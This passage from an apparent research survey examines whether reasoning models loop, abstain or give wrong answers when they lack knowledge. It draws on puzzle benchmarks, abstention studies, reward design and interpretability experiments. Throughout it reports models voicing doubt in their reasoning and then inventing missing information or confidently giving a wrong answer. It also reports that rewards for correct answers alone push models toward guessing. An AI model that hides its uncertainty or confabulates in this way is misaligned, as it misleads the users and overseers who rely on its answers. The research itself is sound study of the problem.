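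Forced answers therefore need careful interpretation. If the answering step has no strict limit of its own, a correct answer may come from reasoning done after the cut. A forced answer is also weak evidence of what the model would have done by itself, since a model that was deliberately withholding a guess might also give one when it had no other option.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

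The best-known argument about token limits began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

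All five reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, became less accurate as the puzzles grew, until accuracy collapsed to almost zero. Their reasoning got longer at first, but near the point of collapse it began to get shorter, even though the models were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales, though it also looks rather like giving up.

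Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, objected that the tests had measured the wrong thing. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution takes 40,950 tokens for twelve disks and 81,910 for thirteen, and the second figure exceeds the token limit. Several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The River Crossing tests had a worse flaw, because the original study marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

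Lawsen was right about the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than twelve disks and crossings of six or more pairs. But most of the collapse remains after these corrections. It began at seven or eight disks, and Lawsen estimates that listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. The models also typically made an illegal move around move 40 of the 255 that eight disks require, and a token limit that cuts off the end of a list doesn't explain an error that early.

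River Crossing is a smaller example of the same thing. Performance mostly collapsed starting at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, counts 2^(2n+1) possible arrangements for n pairs, or 128 for three pairs, before excluding the unsafe ones. Working through that many should not take more than 64,000 tokens.

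Lawsen corrected an early draft of the comment, which had assumed that a model had to write out the whole list again after each move. That would have exhausted the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse, but readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. The evidence is a model that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That model did withhold part of an answer and give a reason, but the reason was length, and a model that can write a program to produce the full list isn't missing the knowledge.

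Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, added that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability pᵐ. At p = 0.9999, it would complete the 8,191 moves for thirteen disks only 44% of the time. At 0.99, it would complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 8% of the time, so accuracy can collapse without any change in how the model works. But the size of the puzzle itself also seems to have made the model less reliable. With a constant p, the first error would come after about the same number of moves in any large tower, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

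Khan and colleagues also report that, without tools, o4-mini failed to solve River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, and that it sometimes declared solvable versions "logically impossible". With access to Python, it solved the five-pair version and one with twenty pairs and a boat for four. Lawsen had argued that models got low scores for recognising that puzzles were impossible. Since o4-mini also called solvable puzzles impossible, such a statement is weak evidence that a model has recognised anything. If o4-mini did detect a limitation of its own, it mistook it for a property of the puzzle.

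In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request where the last had ended. The model still failed at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest versions were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, and the model used the most tokens on them. Long answers were therefore not the main difficulty in either puzzle.

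Dellibarda Varela and colleagues noticed that the model used fewer tokens per request once the tower was too big for it, and they interpret this as "implicit recognition of task infeasibility". They then had two copies of the model take turns making moves, and failures began at four disks. In most of these trials, the pair moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule or finishing, and token use stayed high. The researchers suggest that here the agents recognised the puzzle as solvable. If falling effort shows that a model knows it will fail, and steady effort during a failure shows that it knows it could succeed, then token counts can't be evidence against recognition. Neither experiment looked for a signal of recognition inside the model or tested whether such a signal controlled its effort.

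The Apple results are mostly about wrong answers. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses that followed the requested format, which included a list of moves, so their data can't show how often a model gave no answer. In the responses they analysed, models reasoned less about puzzles that were too hard for them and then gave an incorrect solution. If the models reasoned less because they recognised that they didn't know the solution, that recognition didn't stop them from answering.

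### Runs that no limit would finish

When Wang and colleagues let their models run without cutting them off early, 68 of 15,377 runs, or about 0.4%, failed to give a valid answer. So recent models rarely fail to answer multiple-choice questions when they have enough tokens. Token limits don't explain the few failures that remain.

As the limit b grows, ρ(b) should fall towards the share of runs that would never end. A run in which the model repeats a passage word for word may be one of these. Greedy decoding cannot break such a loop, and sampling may not either once the repetition has pushed the probability of continuing close to 1.

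Such runs are common in some models. In tests by Pipis and colleagues with a 30,000-token limit, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in over a third of its greedy runs. Better scoring could label these runs correctly, and forcing an answer might recover something from the text before the loop. Raising the limit to 60,000 tokens would mostly double the repetition and the compute used. The limit determines when such a run stops, but it doesn't cause the repetition, which could still come from a learning error, uncertainty or a recognised gap in knowledge.

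## Whether models loop or answer wrongly when they lack the knowledge

The strong claim holds only if models that lack the knowledge to answer a question usually fail to settle on an answer, rather than giving a wrong one. A fair test would count every outcome on such questions, but the studies that come closest to this all merge or exclude at least one outcome. The evidence also covers hard and unanswerable questions much more than unfamiliar facts.

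### Problems that are too hard

On hard mathematics, some models often loop. OpenThinker3-1.5B did so on 51% of its attempts with greedy decoding. Other models, such as the four that Zhang and colleagues tested, give wrong answers once they have enough tokens to finish.

*How Language Models Fail* looks more closely at how a trace leads to a wrong answer. The researchers gave nine models questions in mathematics, science and programming, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. From these they calculated five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the margin between the two most probable tokens. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is low when a single token dominates and high when many tokens are about equally probable. A simple classifier used the average and the extreme value of each measure to predict whether the final answer would be wrong, both from the whole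 trace and from only its first part, which ranged from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

In 14 of 23 pairs of a model and a dataset, the early part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did. The researchers call this committed failure, because the model seems to choose a wrong path early, after which further tokens only weaken the signal. In the other nine pairs, failure became easier to predict right up to the end of the trace, which they call persistent uncertainty. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 pairs, including all 14 committed pairs and six of the nine persistent ones. In the remaining three, the results were too close to tell either way.

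That success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the 14 successes follow from the sorting rule. A pair counts as committed only if an early part of the trace did better than the whole, which is also what the researchers predict for committed pairs. The early part's advantage was also small, averaging 0.013 on a scale where 1 means that the classifier picks out the failures perfectly.

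The study counts only wrong answers as failures, so even the models it describes as never committing to a reasoning path gave a final answer. If the researchers are right, a model can remain uncertain throughout its reasoning and still answer. This weakens the idea that lasting uncertainty leads a model to withhold its answer, but it doesn't show how often models withhold one.

### Counting past a model's limit

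Counting comes closer to a fair test, because researchers can find the point at which a model can no longer do it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count the items in strings such as "a, a, a, a", making the string longer one item at a time. The task needs no knowledge of the world, yet every model whose limit the researchers could establish lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Accuracy usually stayed near 100% and then collapsed within a narrow range of lengths.

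Dai and Fan retrieved stored reasoning traces from 117 tests of models with reasoning switched on. They took up to sixteen traces per model, spread evenly over the lengths tested, and classified all 697 that had led to a wrong reply or no reply.

| What happened in the trace | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model counted its own copy or numbered list, which had drifted from the original string | 247 | 35% |
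| The model made a slip in a genuine count | 151 | 22% |
| The model stated a number without doing the counting to support it | 104 | 15% |
| The model kept re-checking until it ran out of tokens | 140 | 20% |
| The answer never reached the output | 55 | 8% |

The last two rows, 28% of the failures, cover traces in which the model did not commit to an answer. In the 140 re-checking traces, it recounted the string in nearly identical passes, sometimes reaching the right number and then abandoning it. In the other 55, it reached a number but left it in the reasoning or lost it in formatting. The remaining 72% of failures fall into categories that describe a wrong count.

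This test should have favoured the strong claim, because the instructions told every model to return a single integer and no words. A model that recognised it had lost count could not say so without breaking the rules, so the natural way to hold back would have been to give no number. Most of the failed traces produced a number anyway. In one successful trace, the model abandoned its tally at 93, said it had no precise way to verify the total, and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also admitted a limitation and answered anyway on the random chords, but its answer was wrong.

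For strings longer than a model could reliably count, the median trace used about 2,100 tokens when the answer was right and only slightly more, about 2,700, when it was a wrong number. When the model gave no number, the median was about 6,400, which partly reflects the 8,192-token limit that nearly all of those runs reached.

To test whether that limit caused the failures, Dai and Fan retested sixteen models that had run out of tokens, giving them four times as many. Six now failed by giving wrong answers, eight ran out of tokens again, and two reached the end of the test without a clear result. A short token limit doesn't explain the eight repeat failures, because those models used all 32,768 tokens on strings that mostly had 40 to 100 items, and writing out 100 items takes only about 400 tokens.

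This behaviour was concentrated in a few model families. The sixteen were among 77 models that the researchers had tested with reasoning both on and off, and nine of the sixteen were DeepSeek models. The other 61, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, already gave wrong answers at their limit under the original settings. Anyone who thinks models run out of tokens because they recognise that they cannot count would have to explain why most models with the same inability give a number instead.

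These proportions come from a sample with many strings near or beyond each model's limit, so they don't indicate how often models fail in ordinary use. A language model helped classify the traces, and some providers supply only a summary of the reasoning. The categories describe what the trace shows, which may differ from how the model reached its number.

### Why a guess is the usual response

The way developers train reasoning models helps to explain why wrong answers are so common. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. For problems with checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention or a missing answer. A guess therefore has a higher average reward than not answering, even if it has only a 2% chance of being right.

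In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and c, a value between 0 and 1, for "I don't know". Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than c. At c = 0.8, a model with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.3 on average by guessing and 0.8 by abstaining.

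This reward can go wrong in a revealing way. With standard training methods, models sometimes learned to abstain on every problem, because once a model almost always abstains, it produces too few correct answers to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore trained their models to maximise

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so training strongly pushes a model that always abstains to start solving problems again. The collapse also shows why abstention rates need careful interpretation, since a model that always says "I don't know" abstains on every problem it can't solve without having recognised that it can't solve it.

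On AIME problems, compared with training that rewarded success alone, the most cautious setting cut the share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have abstained on at least 73% of its attempts. It was also instructed to be careful and avoid guessing, but it had learned which problems to decline from rewards alone, without labels marking which were too hard.

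In the published traces, models express doubt after both kinds of training, but what they do next depends on what the training rewarded. After training that rewarded only success, a model called its own reasoning speculative and then wrote that it would guess. After the new training, a model wrote that it was not confident of solving the problem and answered "I don't know". A reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to withhold a guess. The scoring has no separate class for a missing answer, so some of the 79.1% may be runs that never produced one.

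### Questions that nobody could answer

Models' behaviour looks much more like wavering when a question lacks necessary information. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary condition from solvable problems. For example, a problem about how far a runner goes in a week might lose the length of each sprint. They made 582 such problems from GSM8K and 58 from competition mathematics. They counted a reply as an abstention if it identified the missing condition and either declined to answer or asked for the information.

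These are some of their results on the school arithmetic problems. The last two models have no special training in reasoning.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, condition removed | Abstentions, condition removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1,896 | 4,780 | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
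| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |

All four reasoning models wrote at least twice as much when a problem was missing a condition, but only o1 abstained more often than the two ordinary models. On the harder competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's responses grew from 3,200 tokens to 7,268, and it abstained only 3.8% of the time. Reasoning longer about a flawed problem evidently doesn't reliably lead a model to say that the problem is flawed.

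The models usually expressed doubt early, so the increase does not seem to come from slowly working out that something was missing. Fan and colleagues divided the traces into steps and had GPT-4o judge whether each step expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. On the arithmetic problems, four open reasoning models expressed such doubt in 83.3% to 100% of their traces, first doing so between the second and fourth steps on average. DeepSeek-R1 typically raised it at the second step and then continued for about fifty more.

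Most of the extra length therefore comes after the first sign of recognition. The models reread the question, propose values or meanings that would make it solvable, doubt those proposals and start again. DeepSeek-R1's responses used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times on average when a condition was missing and about four times when the problem was complete. This looks like a search for a way to answer, because a model that was holding back after recognising the gap could have stopped at the second step.

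Some of this search is repetitive. For S1.1, another open reasoning model, the average similarity between steps rose from 0.45 on complete problems to 0.50 on flawed ones, where 1 would mean the same content. This small difference doesn't establish that the runs were loops. Fan and colleagues also group all runs that didn't end in an abstention, so their results don't show how many ended in an invented answer and how many had no answer. Liu and colleagues separated these outcomes on flawed mathematics problems and found both invented answers and runs with no answer.

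The early doubts may also be less specific than they appear, because the reported rates cover only flawed problems and reasoning models express doubt about solvable ones too. A simpler test in the same study strengthens this concern. When asked for the values of 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), QwQ-32B expressed doubt in every trace and never abstained. Either the phrases that the judge counted as doubt meant little, or the model noticed the problem and continued anyway.

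Another experiment suggests that models learn to keep going by imitating their training text. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas. On arithmetic problems with a missing condition, Qwen's average response grew from 262 to 2,447 tokens and its abstention rate fell from 34.0% to 5.2%. Its accuracy on complete problems barely changed. Fifty examples are unlikely to have removed Qwen's ability to detect a missing number, but they changed how it responded to one.

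### Newer models and longer traces

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) finds much the same in more recent open models. The study tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Nemotron 3. Half of the questions came from a set of arithmetic problems with a missing variable and half from a broader collection. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model, if so, to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible.

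Every reasoning model was still worse at abstaining when it should than at answering when it could, while the instruction-tuned counterparts showed the opposite pattern overall. The reasoning traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, but the evidence that they were longer is weak, with a posterior probability of 85%. This result is much less dramatic than the doubling that Fan and colleagues reported.

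Tsvilodub and colleagues marked the sentences in which models reasoned about missing information, and found that the models needed no more than about the first quarter of the trace to identify it. They then trained four smaller models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the traces became 44% shorter without a loss of ability on answerable questions. This suggests that the later reasoning was not needed to recognise the gap, since cutting it should otherwise have reduced abstention.

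The researchers also tested people and kept the results of 83 participants. These participants took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, and abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before explaining their choice. The models had to use their own words to raise the possibility that a question was unanswerable.

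Each model could generate up to 10,000 tokens, but the judge recorded only whether it had abstained. A run that looped until the limit would therefore be recorded the same way as one that confidently invented a number. The study gives good evidence that models continue after identifying a gap, but it doesn't estimate how often they never finish.

### Doubt followed by a definite answer

The broadest evidence on abstention comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they sort into six types:

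- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training data ended
- questions whose answer depends on personal opinion
- questions that omit necessary background
- questions where the user's intention is unclear.

One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. A model should ask for the weight or explain why it can't give an amount.

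To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and S1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. On questions where they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where such training improves accuracy most.

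The researchers also followed the Tülu 3 models through several stages of training. Abstention improved on most types of question while the models learned from example answers and human preferences. It then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as one would expect if that stage rewards guessing. Comparing training stages does not test the effect of the reward itself, but the result fits what Arora and colleagues found when they changed the reward.

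Reasoning traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers. Sometimes the model invented the missing information and gave a definite answer despite expressing doubt in its trace. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a model that detects a problem will abstain. When the researchers let the judge read the trace as well as the answer, it flagged more abstentions, but more of them were false alarms on answerable questions. These false alarms were particularly common for S1.1 because its developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

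Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long S1.1 could reason, interrupting it after 512 to 4,096 tokens and inserting the marker that begins a final answer. With more reasoning, the model was more accurate on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, it abstained about as often in one set of arithmetic problems and less often in another. The main comparison also forced an answer, after 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

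Forcing a model to answer hides any loops, so the 24% drop shows only that reasoning models abstain less when they have to respond. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so every rate also includes some error.

### Facts the model never learned

The strong claim applies most naturally to unfamiliar facts, such as the year the Ardmoor bridge opened, but there is the least evidence about these. The closest category in AbstentionBench is questions about events after a model's training data ended. It includes questions whose correct answer has changed since then, so the model lacks the current fact but may well know the old one. A model that knows the old answer is likely to answer wrongly and less likely to loop. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models that answered more questions correctly in this category tended to abstain less often when they should have.

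Other evidence suggests that models that lack the knowledge answer wrongly rather than loop. Ivgi and colleagues saw larger models invent works for fictitious artists. Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning models were less likely to say "I don't know" on factual questions, and Duan and colleagues saw few loops on graduate-level questions.

Models can loop over facts. One edited model spent thousands of tokens trying to recall the title of a television episode. But one case does not show how often a missing fact leads to a loop, and none of these studies reports loop rates for facts that a reasoning model demonstrably lacks. Looping is well documented on long procedures and hard mathematics, where a model may have the knowledge but lose track of the steps. Extending that pattern to missing facts is an assumption, and the evidence on invented answers makes it doubtful.

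## Whether an internal signal of not knowing causes the failure to answer

Models that lack the knowledge mostly seem to answer wrongly, but the runs without an answer could still be the ones in which the model detected that it didn't know. An internal signal of not knowing would have to exist and cause the failure to answer. Zhang and colleagues' classifier suggests that something like this signal exists, since it predicted failures before the reasoning began, although its predictions may have been based partly on how hard the questions were. No classifier can show whether a model acts on the signal.

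### Reading a signal and changing it

Researchers train a probe to predict a label using whatever information in the model's activations helps. The training doesn't test whether later parts of the model use that information. For instance, an unusual name may leave a pattern in the activations that a probe can detect, even if that pattern doesn't affect what the model writes next.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures how often features that look right by correlation have no causal effect. It studies sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into a few active features from a large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a name. In a degraded autoencoder, up to 77% of the features that looked right had no causal effect. In an excellent one, 9% still had none, even though they matched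 almost perfectly. Other features were useless for monitoring but had strong effects when researchers changed them, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a signal is absent.

Testing for a cause means intervening. Suppose that x is the list of numbers that encodes the model's state at some point, and d is a direction of length 1 that supposedly stands for "unknown". Steering adds a multiple of that direction:

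x → x + αd

Ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along it:

x → x − (x · d)d

If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering shows what a signal can do when researchers make it strong. Ablation is more relevant to why an answer is missing, because it shows whether the model depends on the signal in ordinary use.

Removing features and steering with them can both mislead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes features in Qwen3-1.7B that were individually replaceable but jointly necessary, so a feature may play a part even if removing it alone has no effect. The paper also reports that the usual detectors of loops and abnormal length found no degeneration in steered text whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Anyone who steers a model and counts loops therefore has to check for other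 kinds of deterioration too.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The best causal evidence concerns missing facts, such as the year the Ardmoor bridge opened. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate what a model knows about from what it doesn't. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models to complete statements about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

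They then scored each feature by how selectively it responded to unknown names:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that was active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. Ferrando and colleagues kept the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so it had to work for films and cities as well as basketball players. In the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, this feature was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", while its counterpart for known names was active on "Michael Jordan". Features of this kind also responded more often to the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

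To test whether the unknown-name feature causes the model to decline, the researchers asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown names. It declined some of them without any intervention. When they amplified the feature, it declined almost all of them. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the feature's direction, it declined far fewer. They compared these effects with those of ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

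Amplifying the feature also made the model decline a question about a well-known player. The model probably knew the answer, so the feature can cause a refusal and is more than a side effect of not knowing. Amplifying it also interferes with recall, because later parts of the model attend less to the name, including the parts that normally retrieve facts about it.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, declining to answer seems to be the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, unless features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. Michael Jordan's name triggers this suppression, so the model answers that he plays basketball. An unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, doesn't, and the model apologises that it can't find a record of him. When researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly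 random sport. On this account, the model can decline without first detecting a gap in its knowledge.

However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous one that he didn't write. Some of its familiar-name features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline instead. If the Ardmoor bridge were famous but its opening date obscure, this mechanism would probably lead a model to invent a year.

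These features seem to be only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and only interventions that were strong compared with normal activity worked. Ferrando and colleagues likewise steered with about twice the usual magnitude of the model's activations. They caution that this kind of knowledge awareness may be specific to recalling facts and doesn't necessarily imply other forms of self-knowledge.

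These experiments nevertheless support a version of the causal claim, because they show that changing a signal related to missing knowledge changes whether a model answers. But the models either said explicitly that they couldn't answer or invented a fact. They only had to give a short reply, without a long reasoning trace in which to waver. Ferrando and colleagues counted only standard refusal phrases, so they would have recorded even a loop as a failure to refuse.

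### Interventions on loops

Researchers have also intervened on loops, but they changed signals related to repetition. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a search for the features whose activity rose most when a model began to repeat itself endlessly. These features stayed near zero in replies without repetition and remained high throughout a loop. Steering them up or down changed how much the model repeated itself, which is good evidence that they help cause loops.

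These features were also active when the model repeated something for a good reason, although the researchers had expected them to be specific to breakdowns. The researchers decided against suppressing them during training because this might damage normal repetition. The features seem to represent repetition rather than whether the model knows the answer.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* is more relevant to missing knowledge, because its prompts ask for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or the 151 original Pokémon. In one response, the smallest Gemma 4 model listed 47 constellations, mostly correctly, and then filled the remaining 41 places with "Volans". It may have run out of names it could recall, but it continued the list to number 88 without noting any problem.

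Reversing the influence of a single neuron stopped this model from looping on the prompts the researchers had used to choose the edit. With new prompts and random seeds, edits to all four Gemma models reduced looping responses from 46 to 12 out of 384. The researchers had looked for neurons that affected the probability of the next word in the loop, so the results show that a few components can sustain repetition, but not that those components respond to missing knowledge.

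It is also unclear how specific these components are to looping. In the 26-billion-parameter model, and in the smallest model with reasoning switched on, the chosen edits did not have clearly different effects from random edits of the same size. When the researchers repeated their search on six more looping responses for each model, the most influential layer never matched the one they had originally selected. In the smallest model, the layers that most strongly promoted the repeated word weren't the best place to prevent the loop.

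A comparison in the same study bears more directly on the strong claim. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with reasoning on, but never with reasoning off. The weights were the same in both modes, so any gap in its knowledge was the same too. The model may notice the gap only when it has room to check its answers. But the learning-error view can also explain the difference, because the extra room gives the model more chances to step back and repeat.

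To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to intervene before the repetition begins, because a loop can sustain itself once it has started, whatever caused it. None of these experiments strengthened or weakened an internal signal of not knowing and then counted the loops that followed.

### Recognition that doesn't reach the answer

Researchers have directly manipulated a signal that a question can't be answered. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested sixteen models that can interpret video. They generated 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes in which one small change makes the outcome impossible to determine. In some pairs, a wall hides the collision that the question asks about. In others, the video stops while dice are still tumbling, or the question refers to a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

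Their main score is designed to reward only models that answer when they can and abstain when they can't:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable items − abstention on answerable items)

A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 0.292, and the models abstained on 3% to 49% of the unanswerable items. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, they abstained on 34% to 86%. For most models, this instruction hardly affected accuracy on the answerable items. The models could evidently recognise many more of the unanswerable cases than their usual answers suggested.

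Probe results suggested the same thing. Pramono and colleagues trained probes on one type of unanswerable item in Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on another. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.91, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept the best layer for each combination. The average scores were about the same when the researchers used only unanswerable items on which the model had failed to abstain, so the information was present even when it didn't affect the answer.

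The researchers then steered the model with the average difference between its activations on unanswerable and answerable items. Each steering direction came from a different set of scenes from the ones they tested it on. These are the average abstention rates before and after steering, using directions that they had extracted with an ordinary prompt:

| Model and prompt | Answerable items, signal strengthened | Unanswerable items, signal weakened |
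|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary prompt | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, told it may abstain | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, ordinary prompt | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, told it may abstain | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, ordinary prompt | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, told it may abstain | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

The signal affects abstention in all three models, but in Qwen3-VL-8B, strengthening it has almost no effect unless the prompt permits abstention. Pramono and colleagues compare the prompt to a gate that lets an existing signal through to the output. This dependence on the prompt is only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so it isn't a general property of such models.

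In the first row of the table, the model has a strong internal signal that the evidence is missing but doesn't say so. If the strong claim is right that a model that can't abstain acts on such a signal by not committing to an answer, many of these runs should end without one. We can't tell from the study whether they did, because the judges recorded only whether a response abstained. Pramono and colleagues call every failure to abstain on an unanswerable item a confabulation, which would include a run that ended without an answer.

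The signal also isn't a general sense of not knowing. Directions from scenes with hidden evidence, and from flawed questions about the same scenes in full view, transferred well to other kinds of scene. They produced 75% abstention on answerable items when the prompt allowed abstaining. Directions from scenes that ended too early, and from flawed questions about their complete versions, produced only 15%, although the direction from the early endings worked well on scenes of its own type. A wall in front of the action makes it obvious that something is missing, while an interrupted video may look complete. In every case, the missing item is evidence in the video, not a fact the model never learned.

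Liu and colleagues do count non-commitment separately in their study of flawed mathematics problems. Besides interrupting fixated runs, they trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable problems as the reasoning went on. The probes' accuracy rose through the trace and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. They then built a monitor that ends the reasoning early when the probe indicates that a problem is unanswerable. The monitor also adds a warning that the question may lack information, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it does.

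Another test used the monitor without the warning, to show what the models do when they are just made to stop. The table gives the results on 284 unanswerable problems.

| Model and treatment | Abstained | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, left alone | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, stopped early | 26.1% | 33.4% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, stopped and warned | 60.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% |
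| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, left alone | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, stopped early | 43.5% | 35.2% | 21.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, stopped and warned | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, left alone | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, stopped early | 59.2% | 30.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, stopped and warned | 75.3% | 12.4% | 12.3% |

If these models had been failing to answer because they recognised the flaw, stopping them early should have turned most of the missing answers into abstentions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about two thirds of the drop in missing answers was matched by a rise in abstentions. For Qwen3-8B, slightly more than half was matched by a rise in invented answers. These are net changes, so they don't show what happened in individual runs, but they suggest that the models were ready to abstain in some cases and were heading towards an invented answer in others.

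The warning made a much larger difference to abstention. It works by telling the model in words that information may be missing, so its success doesn't show that strengthening the model's own signal would have the same effect. The probe decided when to intervene, and the model's activations were more useful for this than its intermediate answers. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe raised abstention to 73.9%, while a monitor that waited for the model to answer "I don't know" when prompted raised it only to 41.6%, so the probe made better use of the activations than the model did.

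### Wrong answers with the right one available

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at a model's next-token probabilities just before it began answering short factual questions. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer, so that different names for the same thing counted together.

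In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. Tokens that could begin one of these names had a combined probability of 0.501, including 0.244 on "Saint", 0.131 on "C" and 0.115 on "St". But the most probable single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.312. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong answer even though the right one had a higher total probability.

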